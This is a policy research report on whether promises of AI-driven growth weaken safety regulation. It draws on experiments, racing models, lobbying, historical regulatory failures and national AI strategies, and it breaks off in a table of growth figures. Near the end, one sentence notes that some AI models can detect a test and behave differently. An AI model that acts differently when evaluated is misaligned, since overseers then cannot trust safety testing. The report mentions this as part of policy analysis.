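The best experiment on politicians, reported in *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024), measured their attention. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with a think tank to email about 7,300 American state legislators. Some emails told a story about, for example, the growing competition between the United States and China or the wrongful arrest of a man after a facial recognition error. Others gave expert information, and a control group received only background on the think tank. Schiff and Schiff then counted who clicked on the links or signed up for a webinar.

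According to *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, the full paper on the experiment, expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control group and stories raised it by 34%. Emails about economic and technological competition did no better than emails about ethics. So legislators pay attention to the economic case for AI, but also to the case for caution. A click also doesn't show how a legislator would vote on a compute threshold. And because the economic emails mixed prosperity with rivalry, the experiment can't separate the appeal of growth from the fear of China.

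*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) provides more direct evidence that good news can weaken support for rules. In its online experiment with 2,142 Americans, a positive account of AI's environmental effects lowered support for regulation. This fits the experiments on perceived risk, though the account concerned environmental benefits rather than growth, and the participants were not officials.

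When asked to choose between AI safety and innovation or national leadership, the public tends to choose safety. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in seven countries in which people compared regulatory proposals with varying features and, on average, favoured safety over innovation. In an April 2026 poll reported in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), most American voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Americans do care about leading, as RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* shows, but many apparently would not give up safety for it. Poll answers have no direct consequences for respondents, and the same voters might decide differently if their jobs were at stake. Still, if growth promises are loosening AI rules, public demand is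 probably not the main reason.

### Racing against rivals

Competition could loosen safety limits even if everyone estimated the risk correctly, as a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues shows. In the model, firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe.

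Any firm that hurries can build AGI sooner, but a firm with rivals also improves its chance of building it first, while everyone bears the added danger. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry therefore spends more on speed and less on safety. As a result, AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

Past a certain number of firms, reaching AGI has a negative expected value even for the firm that gets there. An example with invented numbers shows why the firms race anyway. Four equally matched firms compete for a prize worth 100. A catastrophe would cost each of them 1,000, and its probability is 15%. The winner's expected payoff is

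0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 1,000 = −65

A firm that drops out while the others continue has an expected payoff of −150, because it gives up the prize but still suffers any catastrophe. If it stays in, with a one-in-four chance of winning, its expected payoff is about −129. All four firms would be better off if nobody built AGI, but no firm gains by dropping out on its own. A firm would stay in even if its participation raised the probability of catastrophe from 15% to 17%. If a growth promise doubled the value of the prize, the firm would stay in even if the probability rose to 19%.

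In the model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI forward. When there are only a few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety, but when there are many, it makes AGI more dangerous. A cap on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe if only a few companies were racing.

A government can change these incentives by imposing the same rule on every firm. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Bueno de Mesquita suggests that firms may support regulation because such a rule relieves them of the pressure to cut safety to keep up. The model helps explain why some heads of AI companies have called for stronger rules while investing billions in the technology.

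No higher authority can impose a common rule on governments that race each other. They should care more than a firm does about a catastrophe that kills their own citizens, but they may also see second place as a threat to national survival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, or pause. In the model, racing carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe that would hit both. Both states race if they are almost level and fear losing more than catastrophe, and both pause if catastrophe would be bad enough. Between these cases, each may be willing to pause only if it trusts the other to do the same, or the leader may pause while the other state tries to overtake.

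The model divides the harm from a catastrophe by the benefit of winning safely. If a promise of growth doubles that benefit, the ratio halves, which could turn a stable pause into a race. Roussel and colleagues are more hopeful because they think governments increasingly recognise the danger. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence. Their model also leaves out the difficulty of checking that a rival has paused.

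*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much bleaker conclusion. In its model of an American race with China, both sides suffer the catastrophe whoever causes it, so the risk doesn't affect either side's decision whether to move first, leaving only the fear of coming second. This result depends on whether a state can reduce the danger by holding back. Restraint achieves nothing if the rival will build the same system just as carelessly, but the shared risk matters again if restraint slows the rival or gives both sides time to make the technology safer. A regulator who hears that "China will do it anyway" should therefore ask how quickly and safely China would do it.

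*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* finds that races between states are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. Growth promises that describe AI as a prize for whoever develops it first encourage governments to believe they are in such a race, whether or not they are.

There is less experimental evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers predicted fewer unsafe choices at 90% than at 60% but found no difference.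 Players' general appetite for risk did not predict their choices either.

In a later analysis of 338 players, people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and players who were behind chose it more often than players who were ahead. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so its findings need to be replicated. In the game, a setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a catastrophe from frontier AI would harm everyone. Still, the results suggest that telling a government it is falling behind could affect its choices more than giving it a new estimate of the danger.

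Competition can also slow companies down. In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), the advantage of moving first can make firms deploy AI too early, but they may also wait too long because they want to learn from their rivals' mistakes.

### Lobbying and threats to leave

Companies can put competitive pressure on a regulator by arguing that a rule will drive growth elsewhere. They usually cite a large estimate of what AI will add to the economy and treat the rule as a threat to all of it. Suppose AI is expected to add $500 billion a year to output, and a testing requirement would delay that gain by one month. The delay would have a one-time cost of about $42 billion. A lobbyist who counts the whole $500 billion as the rule's cost overstates the first year's cost twelvefold, even if the forecast is right.

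Investment by a rival country can serve the same purpose. Roussel and colleagues describe how the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, responded to the call for a ban on superintelligence by pointing to Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion. It warned that if America stopped alone it would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, describes the tactic more bluntly in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

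A threat to relocate is more specific than a promise of growth. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, and within days said that it had no plans to go. The Act also covers foreign companies that offer their models in the EU, so OpenAI could have escaped it only by giving up its European customers. Threats to move research jobs or data centres are easier to carry out. A government that gives in keeps the jobs and tax revenue, while people everywhere share the extra risk of catastrophe. If it refuses, it may lose the jobs and still face the risk.

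Spending on lobbying has grown quickly. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on US federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023. In August 2025, investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million that opposes strict state AI laws. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl estimated the digital industry's lobbying spending in Brussels at €151 million a year in 2025, though that covers every digital issue, not just AI.

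These sums show how much companies care about the rules, but not how much the spending changed them. Companies may spend most when a strict law is likely to pass, so high spending can accompany tighter limits. Reddy (2026), in *Why AI Governance Keeps Prioritising Speed Over Safety*, describes a self-reinforcing loop in which governments that feel insecure promote investment in AI, and lobbying grows with investment and weakens regulation. The loop is plausible, but Reddy does not measure it. Lobbying probably works best on an agency that must both promote an industry and keep it safe, or on a state that has put its own money into AI.

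### Trust and adoption

Growth could also be a reason for stricter rules. Richer people put a higher value on staying alive, and if customers avoid AI because they distrust it, a credible safety rule could speed up adoption and so growth.

The perception experiments offer some indirect support. In the study by Finucane and colleagues, students read a text that described nuclear power as low-risk, partly because of close federal regulation and inspectors at every plant. Their average rating of the risk then fell from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale, and their rating of the benefits rose from 5.25 to 6.02. In the replication by Efendic and colleagues, reading about low risks raised the rated benefits of the three technologies by an average of 0.74 points. But the nuclear text also cited a good accident record, so regulation may not explain the changes in the students' ratings, and nobody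 had to buy or use anything. The students only read that the regulation was strict, so a weak rule with good publicity might reassure people just as well.

American voters seem to want AI with safeguards. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's June survey of 1,007 likely voters, respondents preferred required safeguards to both a ban and no regulation. The institute campaigns for AI safety, but most of its questions included the strongest objection to each option. Voters who want safeguards still may not use AI more once those safeguards exist.

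Distrust may already be slowing data centre construction. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49% of Americans oppose new data centres in their area and 21% support them. Local opposition can delay the investment that the promised growth depends on. But many communities worry about electricity costs and other local effects, which a rule requiring developers to test their models for dangerous abilities would not address.

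A safety rule might help companies more if they are waiting to see what goes wrong for their rivals, as in the model by Choi and colleagues. If a regulator tested new systems and published the results, those companies could learn about the dangers without waiting for a rival's accident. Some would adopt AI sooner, which would add growth without requiring the regulator to accept more risk.

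## Did growth promises loosen safety limits in earlier technology booms?

Experiments and models suggest that a promise of growth could sway a regulator. One way to check whether this has happened is to look at industries that governments once promoted as eagerly as they now promote AI. The usual examples are nuclear power, aviation, offshore oil and British banking. Oversight failed publicly in all four, and critics often blamed competing mandates, which required an agency both to promote an industry and to keep it safe.

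### Nuclear power

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), predicted that the next generation would have electricity "too cheap to meter". That year Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and made the AEC responsible for both encouraging them and protecting the public from their reactors.

Few companies wanted to build nuclear plants. A 1957 study for the Atomic Energy Commission estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Insurers would cover only $60 million per plant. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act, which passed with little controversy, according to EBSCO's *Price-Anderson Act Limits Nuclear Liability*. The government would pay up to $500 million on top of the private insurance, and victims could not sue anyone for more. The total, $560 million, was 8% of the study's estimate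 of property damage. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* credits the cap with helping to attract private investment.

This change has the clearest link to a growth promise of any in the four industries. The Act did not change the safety standards for reactors, but it encouraged companies to build reactors that they might otherwise have thought too risky, and it spared the owners the cost of the worst accidents. It also had a justification besides growth, because without it the victims of a large accident might have had to sue a bankrupt utility. Congress later made the terms stricter. The Congressional Research Service (2025) puts the cap at about $16.3 billion per accident, which is 29 times the original figure, or perhaps two and a half times after adjusting for inflation. Reactor owners now fund that coverage themselves.

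The AEC's own rules are harder to judge. The NRC recounts that a growing number of critics in the 1960s called them too weak on radiation, reactor safety and where plants could be built. At hearings on emergency cooling systems in 1972 and 1973, some of the AEC's experts said they doubted the calculations behind its rules. The AEC wanted reactors built, which gave it a motive to overlook such doubts. But nobody had much experience running large reactors, and manufacturers made them several times bigger within a decade. The AEC also had diplomatic reasons to promote reactors, because the United States wanted to show the world a peaceful use for nuclear energy.

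By 1974, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that different agencies should promote and regulate it. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had done both, and created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), with safety as its only mission. The 1973 oil embargo had also given Congress a reason to want a separate agency for energy research. The NRC (2014) still credits the split with making American oversight credible.

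Four years after the NRC opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission concluded that some of the old promotional attitude had survived at the NRC, which had inherited the AEC's regulatory staff. According to *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2001), the commission's recommendations led to the NRC's numerical safety goals.

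According to the NRC, an early draft of those goals described them as the agency's view of acceptable risk and of "safety-cost tradeoffs". The final version of 1986 kept the limit of 0.1% on added risk for people living near a plant and applied a similar limit to cancer. It also required that the risk to society from nuclear power be comparable to or lower than the risk from what the NRC later called "viable competing technologies" for generating electricity. This is a sensible way to count benefits, because it allows a reactor to be as dangerous as a coal plant that produces the same electricity but does not raise the limit in return for a promise of cheaper electricity or more jobs.

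Travers explains that the goals mainly affected the guidelines for deciding when an existing plant must make safety improvements. They were not binding regulations, but they could restrain the regulator as well as the industry, because the operator of a plant that already met them could argue against further upgrades. Concern about growth has also returned. In 2024 Congress ordered the NRC to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy, and since 2025 the government has pressed for faster approvals, partly to power data centres.

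### Aviation

In 1958, Congress created what is now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It wanted air travel to grow and required the agency to promote flying as well as regulate it. In May 1996, a ValuJet airliner crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. According to Lunken's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?*, critics suggested that the FAA had let the airline cut costs at the expense of safety.

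Transportation Secretary Federico Peña asked Congress to give the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) a single primary mission, "safety and only safety". Congress amended the law in October 1996, but the change was much smaller than one senator suggested by declaring in the Congressional Record that the bill would settle the question for good. In its report on the final bill, the U.S. Congress (1996) explained that it did not intend to change the FAA's organization or functions, but to address "any public perceptions that might exist" of a conflict between promoting aviation and regulating its safety. The House had proposed deleting the promotional language from one section of the law, but the final bill used the Senate's wording, which kept that language and added safety. The U.S. Code's *Promotion of civil aeronautics and safety of air commerce* still requires the FAA to "encourage the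 development of civil aeronautics".

The more important change came later, when manufacturers took on more of the checking. The FAA had delegated some certification work to manufacturers' employees for more than 50 years, but in 2005 it set up a broader scheme that let more companies, including Boeing, perform more tasks on its behalf. In 2013, while Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks (32%) to the company. The standards that the aircraft had to meet stayed the same, but by November 2016, four months before it received approval, Boeing had 79 of 91 tasks (87%), according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

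Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. Their new flight-control system, which could push the nose down, relied on a single sensor. The House committee found that Boeing employees acting for the FAA had failed to pass on important safety information, partly because no rule required them to. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of these employees reported "undue pressure". The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts on the 737 MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection to support Boeing's business interests.

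Commercial pressure clearly mattered. Boeing was racing to match a more efficient Airbus aircraft, and JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists this pressure among the committee's five main factors, along with faulty design assumptions and concealment by Boeing. The influence of a national growth promise is less clear. The FAA delegated work largely because it had too few staff and because manufacturers knew their increasingly complex aircraft better than it did. The committee concluded that the FAA had also grown complacent after years of remarkable safety, with only one passenger death on American airlines from 2010 to 2018. Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, but it is based on about 600,000 pages of records, and the figures on delegated tasks come from the government's inspector general.

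Congress was still expanding delegation shortly before the first crash. In the Congressional Record (2018), the chairman of the House transportation committee introduced that year's aviation bill as "critical to our economy". The resulting law told the FAA to lift certain low- and medium-risk limits on delegation if a company asked. This provision cannot explain the crashes, because the FAA had approved the 737 MAX in 2017. But legislators did loosen enforcement in a bill that they promoted partly on economic grounds. Congress removed the provision in 2020, after the fatal crashes, as the notes to the U.S. Code show.

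### Offshore oil

Offshore drilling promised domestic energy and public revenue. From 1982 the Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department, leased seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the proceeds and supervised safety. In 1995 Congress waived some of the payments due on oil from deep water to encourage drilling there.

Safety practice changed too slowly as the offshore oil industry moved into deeper water. In the 1990s the US regulator, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), asked companies to adopt safety-management plans voluntarily. The plans were still not compulsory in April 2010, when BP's well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, killing 11 workers on the Deepwater Horizon rig and releasing several million barrels of oil. A presidential commission later found that the agency's resources had not kept pace with the industry. AI rules based on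 a fixed compute threshold can similarly become outdated as the technology changes.

Within about a month, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that he would break up MMS, citing its "three distinct and conflicting missions". A new office took over revenue collection in 2010, and separate bureaus took over leasing and safety in 2011. The department also made safety-management plans compulsory.

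Christopher Carrigan, a scholar of regulation, disputes the explanation behind the break-up. According to a review of his work by the GW Regulatory Studies Center, MMS had deliberately kept its revenue and safety staff apart because officials in 1982 believed that close contact between the two had caused the government to neglect revenue collection. The separation made coordination difficult, and revenue collection suffered most.

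Carrigan finds the conflict between leasing and safety more plausible. Staff from the two sides worked closely together, so pressure to open new areas could reach the people who supervised drilling. But over the agency's last 15 years, that pressure came from politicians and the public. A separate safety bureau would have faced the same politicians, though it might have resisted them more easily. The companies' mistakes on the well also contributed to the disaster, and better supervision might not have caught all of them.

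### British banking

Before the financial crisis, British ministers presented the City of London, the country's financial centre, as a source of growth that heavy regulation could drive abroad. In 2005 Gordon Brown, then in charge of the Treasury, promised business leaders "not just a light touch but a limited touch". The law required the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which supervised banks, to consider the country's competitive position, although it had no duty to promote the banks.

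Light-touch supervision was mostly a matter of practice. The FSA concentrated on whether a bank had proper systems and managers, and seldom challenged its business model. The FSA allowed up to three years between full assessments of Northern Rock, a mortgage lender that depended on short-term borrowing from financial markets. In September 2007 Northern Rock suffered the first run on a British bank since 1866. A year later the government had to rescue Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), eventually putting in about £45 billion. In its 2011 review of RBS's failure, the FSA described sustained political pressure to keep supervision light and protect London's competitive position.

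Speeches from before the crisis support the FSA's account, although a failed regulator has an obvious reason to blame politicians. But large banks also failed in the United States, Germany and Ireland, under different supervisors. International rules let banks fund as little as 2% of their risk-weighted assets with ordinary shareholders' money, and many economists believed that markets could price risk correctly. A national regulator could have been stricter than the international minimum. Canada also limited banks' total borrowing, and none of its banks failed in the crisis.

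In 2013, Parliament replaced the FSA with a conduct regulator and a prudential regulator, the latter of which became part of the Bank of England. It also dropped the reference to competitiveness. In 2023, it gave both regulators an objective to support the economy's international competitiveness and growth, particularly in financial services. This objective is secondary to their main duties, such as keeping banks sound.

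Some rules have since become looser. The prudential regulator postponed the latest international capital rules to January 2027, citing uncertainty about when the United States would adopt them. In December 2025 a Bank of England committee lowered its benchmark for banks' core capital from 14% of risk-weighted assets to 13%. The committee attributed the change partly to banks holding safer assets and to better measurement of risk. It also had a duty to support government policy on growth long before 2023. The new objective may have contributed to these changes, but the regulators might have made them anyway. It is also not yet clear whether the changes have made a crisis more likely.

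### Do competing mandates make regulators worse?

Carrigan (2012) points out in *Structured to Fail* that people tend to overestimate how common something is when the examples are memorable, so the most famous failures are a poor guide to how often competing mandates cause trouble. He therefore compared 144 American federal agencies, using the White House budget office's scores between 2002 and 2008 for how well their programs achieved their goals.

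The 38 agencies that combined regulation with other work scored an average of 47.9 out of 100. The other 106 averaged 56.9, and the 11 that only regulated averaged 63.3. If the 38 and the 106 performed equally well, a gap of at least 9 points between them would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. The gap was about 9.5 points after Carrigan allowed for differences in funding and either the agencies' political leanings or the departments they belonged to.

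So combining roles seems to go with worse performance. But the mixed agencies' regulatory programs scored about the same on average as their other programs, 49.0 against 48.2. If the agencies had been sacrificing safety to promote industry, the regulatory programs should have scored lower. Carrigan's later chapters suggest that unclear goals, poor coordination and political pressure all contribute to the worse performance. Staff in the mixed agencies were slightly less likely to feel strongly that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals.

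Officials in the George W. Bush administration assigned the scores, and agencies with more conservative leanings scored substantially higher, though Carrigan controlled for this. Because the scores measured only whether agencies met their goals, an agency that set itself an easy safety target and met it would look successful.

Many of the agencies Carrigan counted as mixed had no duty to promote the industry they regulated, and this limitation matters more for growth promises. He counted an agency as mixed if it had at least one regulatory program and at least one of any other kind, such as funding research or providing a service. Although his figures are good evidence that mixed agencies struggle in general, they are weak evidence about agencies that had to promote the industry they regulated, as the AEC did.

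Based on his history of MMS, he expects a cycle in which politicians combine functions so that staff can coordinate, split them after a disaster, and may combine them again once the lack of coordination becomes a nuisance. Banking followed a different course. After the crisis, some critics argued that the US Federal Reserve should not both set interest rates and supervise banks, but Congress left it with both jobs. Britain, which had a separate bank supervisor, moved supervision into its central bank. Both systems had failed, and Britain adopted a version of the structure that some critics in the US blamed.

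### Steamboats and recombinant DNA

The US government tightened safety limits on steamboats while they were driving economic growth. Steamboats carried much of the trade that opened up the Mississippi valley. The US patent office counted 233 boiler explosions between 1816 and 1848, with 2,562 deaths. Congress passed a weak inspection law in 1838 and a much stronger one in 1852. The 1852 law required pressure tests and licensed engineers, limited the working pressure of a standard boiler to 110 pounds per square inch, and created a corps of federal inspectors.

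Several conditions helped a strong steamboat safety law pass. The victims were often the industry's own passengers, so safer boats were good for business. Engineers at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia, working partly with federal money, had shown in the 1830s that ordinary causes an inspector could check for, such as excess pressure and poor iron, could explain the explosions. Compliance was also cheap compared with the value of the trade. Even so, the law came about 40 years after steamboats reached the Mississippi, and it did not cover boats that carried only freight. Deaths from explosions fell afterwards, but in 1865 more than 1,000 people died when the boilers of the Sultana exploded near Memphis.

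By contrast, the rules on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, were loosened over time. Scientists worried that a modified bacterium might spread a dangerous gene, and in 1974 leading researchers called for a pause on some experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines for the research it funded, banning certain experiments and requiring others to take place in highly secure laboratories. NIH began to relax the guidelines substantially in 1978 and relaxed them further in the early 1980s.

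By then biotechnology also held the promise of economic growth. Genentech, one of the first companies in the field, was founded in 1976 and announced in 1978 that bacteria had made human insulin. But scientists had also learned more about the danger. Specialists concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of bacteria was unlikely to survive and spread outside the lab. To test the worst fears, government researchers put DNA from a mouse virus into such bacteria and found that the bacteria did not infect mice.

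The regulator seems to have relaxed its rules because the estimated risk had fallen, without accepting more risk. The historian Susan Wright argues instead that commercial and scientific competition led to looser rules faster than the evidence justified. The timing gives her some support, since NIH approved its first big relaxation in December 1978, and the mouse results were not published until the following March. But later evidence was mostly reassuring, and decades of routine use have not produced the epidemic that people feared. When good evidence and an economic motive both favor loosening a rule, it is hard to tell which of them changed it.

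### How far the comparison with AI goes

In most of these cases the government kept the number or standard that defined acceptable risk but delegated checks, inspected less often, left a safety measure voluntary or limited what a company would pay after an accident. Governments could loosen AI rules in the same ways without changing their compute thresholds. Boeing is the closest precedent because frontier developers do most of the safety testing on their own models and know far more about them than any regulator. A useful warning sign would be a rise in the share of required tests that nobody outside the company repeats.

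The history also suggests that creating a separate AI safety agency would help less than its supporters hope. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission inherited its predecessor's habits, the pressure on the US Minerals Management Service came from outside the agency, and the UK's Financial Services Authority gave in to pressure from ministers even though it had no duty to promote banks. An independent agency would still need enough expert staff and politicians willing to let it slow down a favoured industry.

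AI developers can move research and data centres to another country, as a bank can move business to New York, but an oil company that wants the oil under the Gulf of Mexico has to accept American rules. A government that hopes for growth from AI therefore has more reason than the regulators of offshore drilling had to fear that strict rules will drive companies away.

Evidence about danger is also harder to get for AI than it was for boilers or genetic engineering. An inspector could read a boiler's pressure from a gauge, and biologists could put a virus gene into bacteria and see if mice fell ill. Developers can test an AI model thousands of times, which nobody can do with a reactor meltdown, but they cannot be sure that the tests cover how the model will behave in use. Some models can also detect a test and behave differently. The absence of accidents so far is therefore not enough to show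 that AI has turned out to be safer than people feared.

Almost every time governments tightened safety rules in these industries, they did so after a visible disaster that left them able to respond. After the second 737 MAX crash, regulators around the world grounded the aircraft within days. But if a developer has released a dangerous AI model for anyone to download, no regulator can withdraw all the copies.

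## What do national AI strategies promise, and what do they say about risk?

Governments set out most of their hopes for AI in national strategies, official documents that cover research, skills, public services, data centres and regulation. Researchers compare these strategies by scoring their text. The scores measure what a government chose to emphasise, but not how much risk it accepts.

### How researchers score a strategy

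The simplest way to compare national AI strategies is to check which topics each one covers. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2023) did this for 34 countries in *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies*, grouping the topics into six elements. One element, algorithmic management, consisted of ethics, bias, transparency and trust. Strategies that covered all four went into a "high" cluster and those that covered none went into a "low" one, with a small group in between. The United States was high on all six elements and Canada was low on all six.

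On a checklist, one sentence about bias counts as much as a whole chapter. The scores were also a poor guide to the law. China scored low on algorithmic management, although since 2022 it had required some companies to register their recommendation algorithms with the state. The United States scored high, but Congress had passed no general AI law. Denford and colleagues themselves called the plans "heavily aspirational".

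A newer study, Antoine and Chalmers's *How countries write their AI futures* (May 2026), scores strategies by their meaning instead of using a checklist, so two strategies can score alike even if they use different words. Antoine and Chalmers took the latest strategy of each of 56 countries from x.Machina, a database they co-founded, and scored it on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. They used the scores to calculate how far each text leans towards ethics and regulation or towards growth and innovation, and how much it focuses on delivering results. They then grouped countries with similar profiles.

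| Cluster | Some of its members |
|---|---|
| Balanced (Ethics + Regulation), the largest | Canada, France, Germany, Malaysia, New Zealand, Saudi Arabia, South Korea |
| Growth-oriented (Climate + Data) | Australia, Bangladesh, Brazil, Britain, Denmark, Italy, United States |
| Balanced (Economic + Public) | China, Estonia, Greece, India, Japan, Singapore |
| Low-salience (Ethics + Regulation) | Cyprus, Finland, Jamaica, Malawi, United Arab Emirates |

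Antoine and Chalmers conclude that the familiar division of AI policy into American, European and Chinese models poorly describes what governments write. Their four clusters are just as poor a guide to the rules in force, because members of the European Union appear in all four even though the same AI Act binds them all.

The balance between themes can also mislead. Suppose a strategy scores 5 for ethics and regulation and 6 for growth and innovation, and the next edition scores 5 and 8. The balance has moved towards growth, even though the score for ethics and regulation hasn't fallen. None of the eight themes is catastrophic risk, so a warning about biological weapons and a promise to protect privacy might raise the same score. A country's position also depends on which document the researchers pick. Antoine and Chalmers used the American AI Action Plan of 2025, and they note that the government's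 legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have given the United States a different position.

In 2023 Denford and colleagues judged that the United States was more worried about the dangers of AI than China, India or Japan were. By 2026 its strategy was in the growth-oriented cluster. The difference probably reflects some real change in the US position, since the country had changed presidents in between, but the two studies used different documents and methods.

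### From Bletchley to Delhi

Joint statements from international summits make change over time easier to follow, because many of the same governments sign them. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published, 28 countries and the EU warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The text contains the word "safety" about a dozen times, and "risk" or "risks" even more often. But the same governments were already welcoming efforts to promote "inclusive economic growth" and acknowledging the case for a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation.

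Six months later in Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the EU came closer to setting a risk threshold than governments had before or have since. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), they planned to identify thresholds for severe risk and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. China had signed the statement at Bletchley but did not sign this one.

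The Paris statement (AI Action Summit, 2025) contains no such proposals. It praises the work done at Bletchley and Seoul, notes the voluntary commitments launched there, and names only one kind of risk, to the integrity of information. The omission matters more than any word count because governments had said what they would do about thresholds and by when. This doesn't prove that growth was the reason for the omission, since the Seoul ministers had expressed an ambition, not an obligation, and thresholds for AI are hard to set even for people who want them.

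The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement. The Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank in Washington, reports that they thought it would slow innovation and did too little about security. Since one objection is to too much caution and the other to too little, refusing to sign is weak evidence that a government will accept more risk.

In June 2025 the G7, a group of seven large democracies, issued a statement on AI for prosperity (G7, 2025). The word "safety" does not appear in it, as Kraus (2025) noted in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*. "Safe" occurs once, in a reference to an earlier plan, and the only "risks" mentioned are those of disruption and exclusion for poorer countries. Two years earlier, in a code of conduct drawn up through its Hiroshima AI Process, the G7 had asked developers to test their models for biological threats. The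 2025 statement mentions the Hiroshima process chiefly as a way to increase AI adoption by raising business and consumer confidence.

The declaration that the AI Impact Summit (2026) adopted in Delhi contains neither "risk" nor "safety", as CEPA reports, but it uses "voluntary" ten times. The closest it comes to a warning is the remark that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". "Risk" and "safety" were already missing from a draft of the *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) that the Council of the EU circulated nine days earlier, so negotiators did not remove them at the last minute. That draft was itself a revision, however, so an earlier version may have included them.

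Around 90 countries and organisations endorsed the Delhi text, including China, Russia and the United States. A text that so many governments can sign will rarely commit them to much, and it is weak evidence of how much risk any one of them would accept. The meetings also had different purposes. Britain called its summit to discuss safety, while the G7 leaders wrote mainly about small businesses and public services. A government can also stop using a word without changing the related rule.

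Kraus attributes much of the change in tone to the Trump administration, which distrusted both regulation and international agreements. But he points out that France had changed its position earlier. In late 2023, a year before the American election, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for general-purpose models, although it had proposed that the AI Act cover such models 18 months before. In between, the French developer Mistral had raised €105 million, and Cédric O, a co-founder and former minister, had warned that the costs of the Act could kill the company. The timing suggests that France wanted to protect one promising company, which is a narrower economic motive than national growth. Kraus also mentions rivalry with China, lobbying, and the fact that AI had begun to make money.

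He found one organisation, NATO, that came close to announcing a higher risk tolerance. In a 2025 plan to adopt new technology within 24 months of identifying a need, NATO argued that "some acquisition and procedural risks need to be an inherent part" of moving fast. It meant the risks of buying equipment quickly, not the risk of catastrophe, and its reason for accepting them was military competition.

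G7 leaders returned to the subject of risk in 2026, in a statement about growth. In the *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), from the June summit in Evian, they asked finance ministers and central bankers to discuss the "potential risks" of AI in light of the rapid advance of frontier models, alongside its effects on productivity and jobs. They also asked cybersecurity experts to share more information, but again set no thresholds. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attended a session with the leaders, and that days earlier the American government had ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its frontier models on grounds of national security. More capable models seem to have revived discussion of risk, though no one withdrew a promise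 of prosperity.

### The figures behind the promises

Few governments say how much growth they expect from AI. Britain cited a growth figure from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) when it announced its AI Opportunities Action Plan. India's planning body, NITI Aayog, used an estimate by the consultancy Accenture in its 2018 strategy, and South Korea included a growth figure in its 2019 national strategy. The European Commission's best-known number is the size of its InvestAI programme. The "AI Plus" plan from China's cabinet, the State Council, sets targets for AI use. The American AI Action Plan has no headline growth target, so the table uses Stargate, a data-centre project that OpenAI and its partners announced at the White House.

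| | Figure or target | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Productivity growth up to 1.5 percentage points a year higher, worth up to £47 billion a year on average over a decade | January 2025 | Government announcement, using an IMF estimate |
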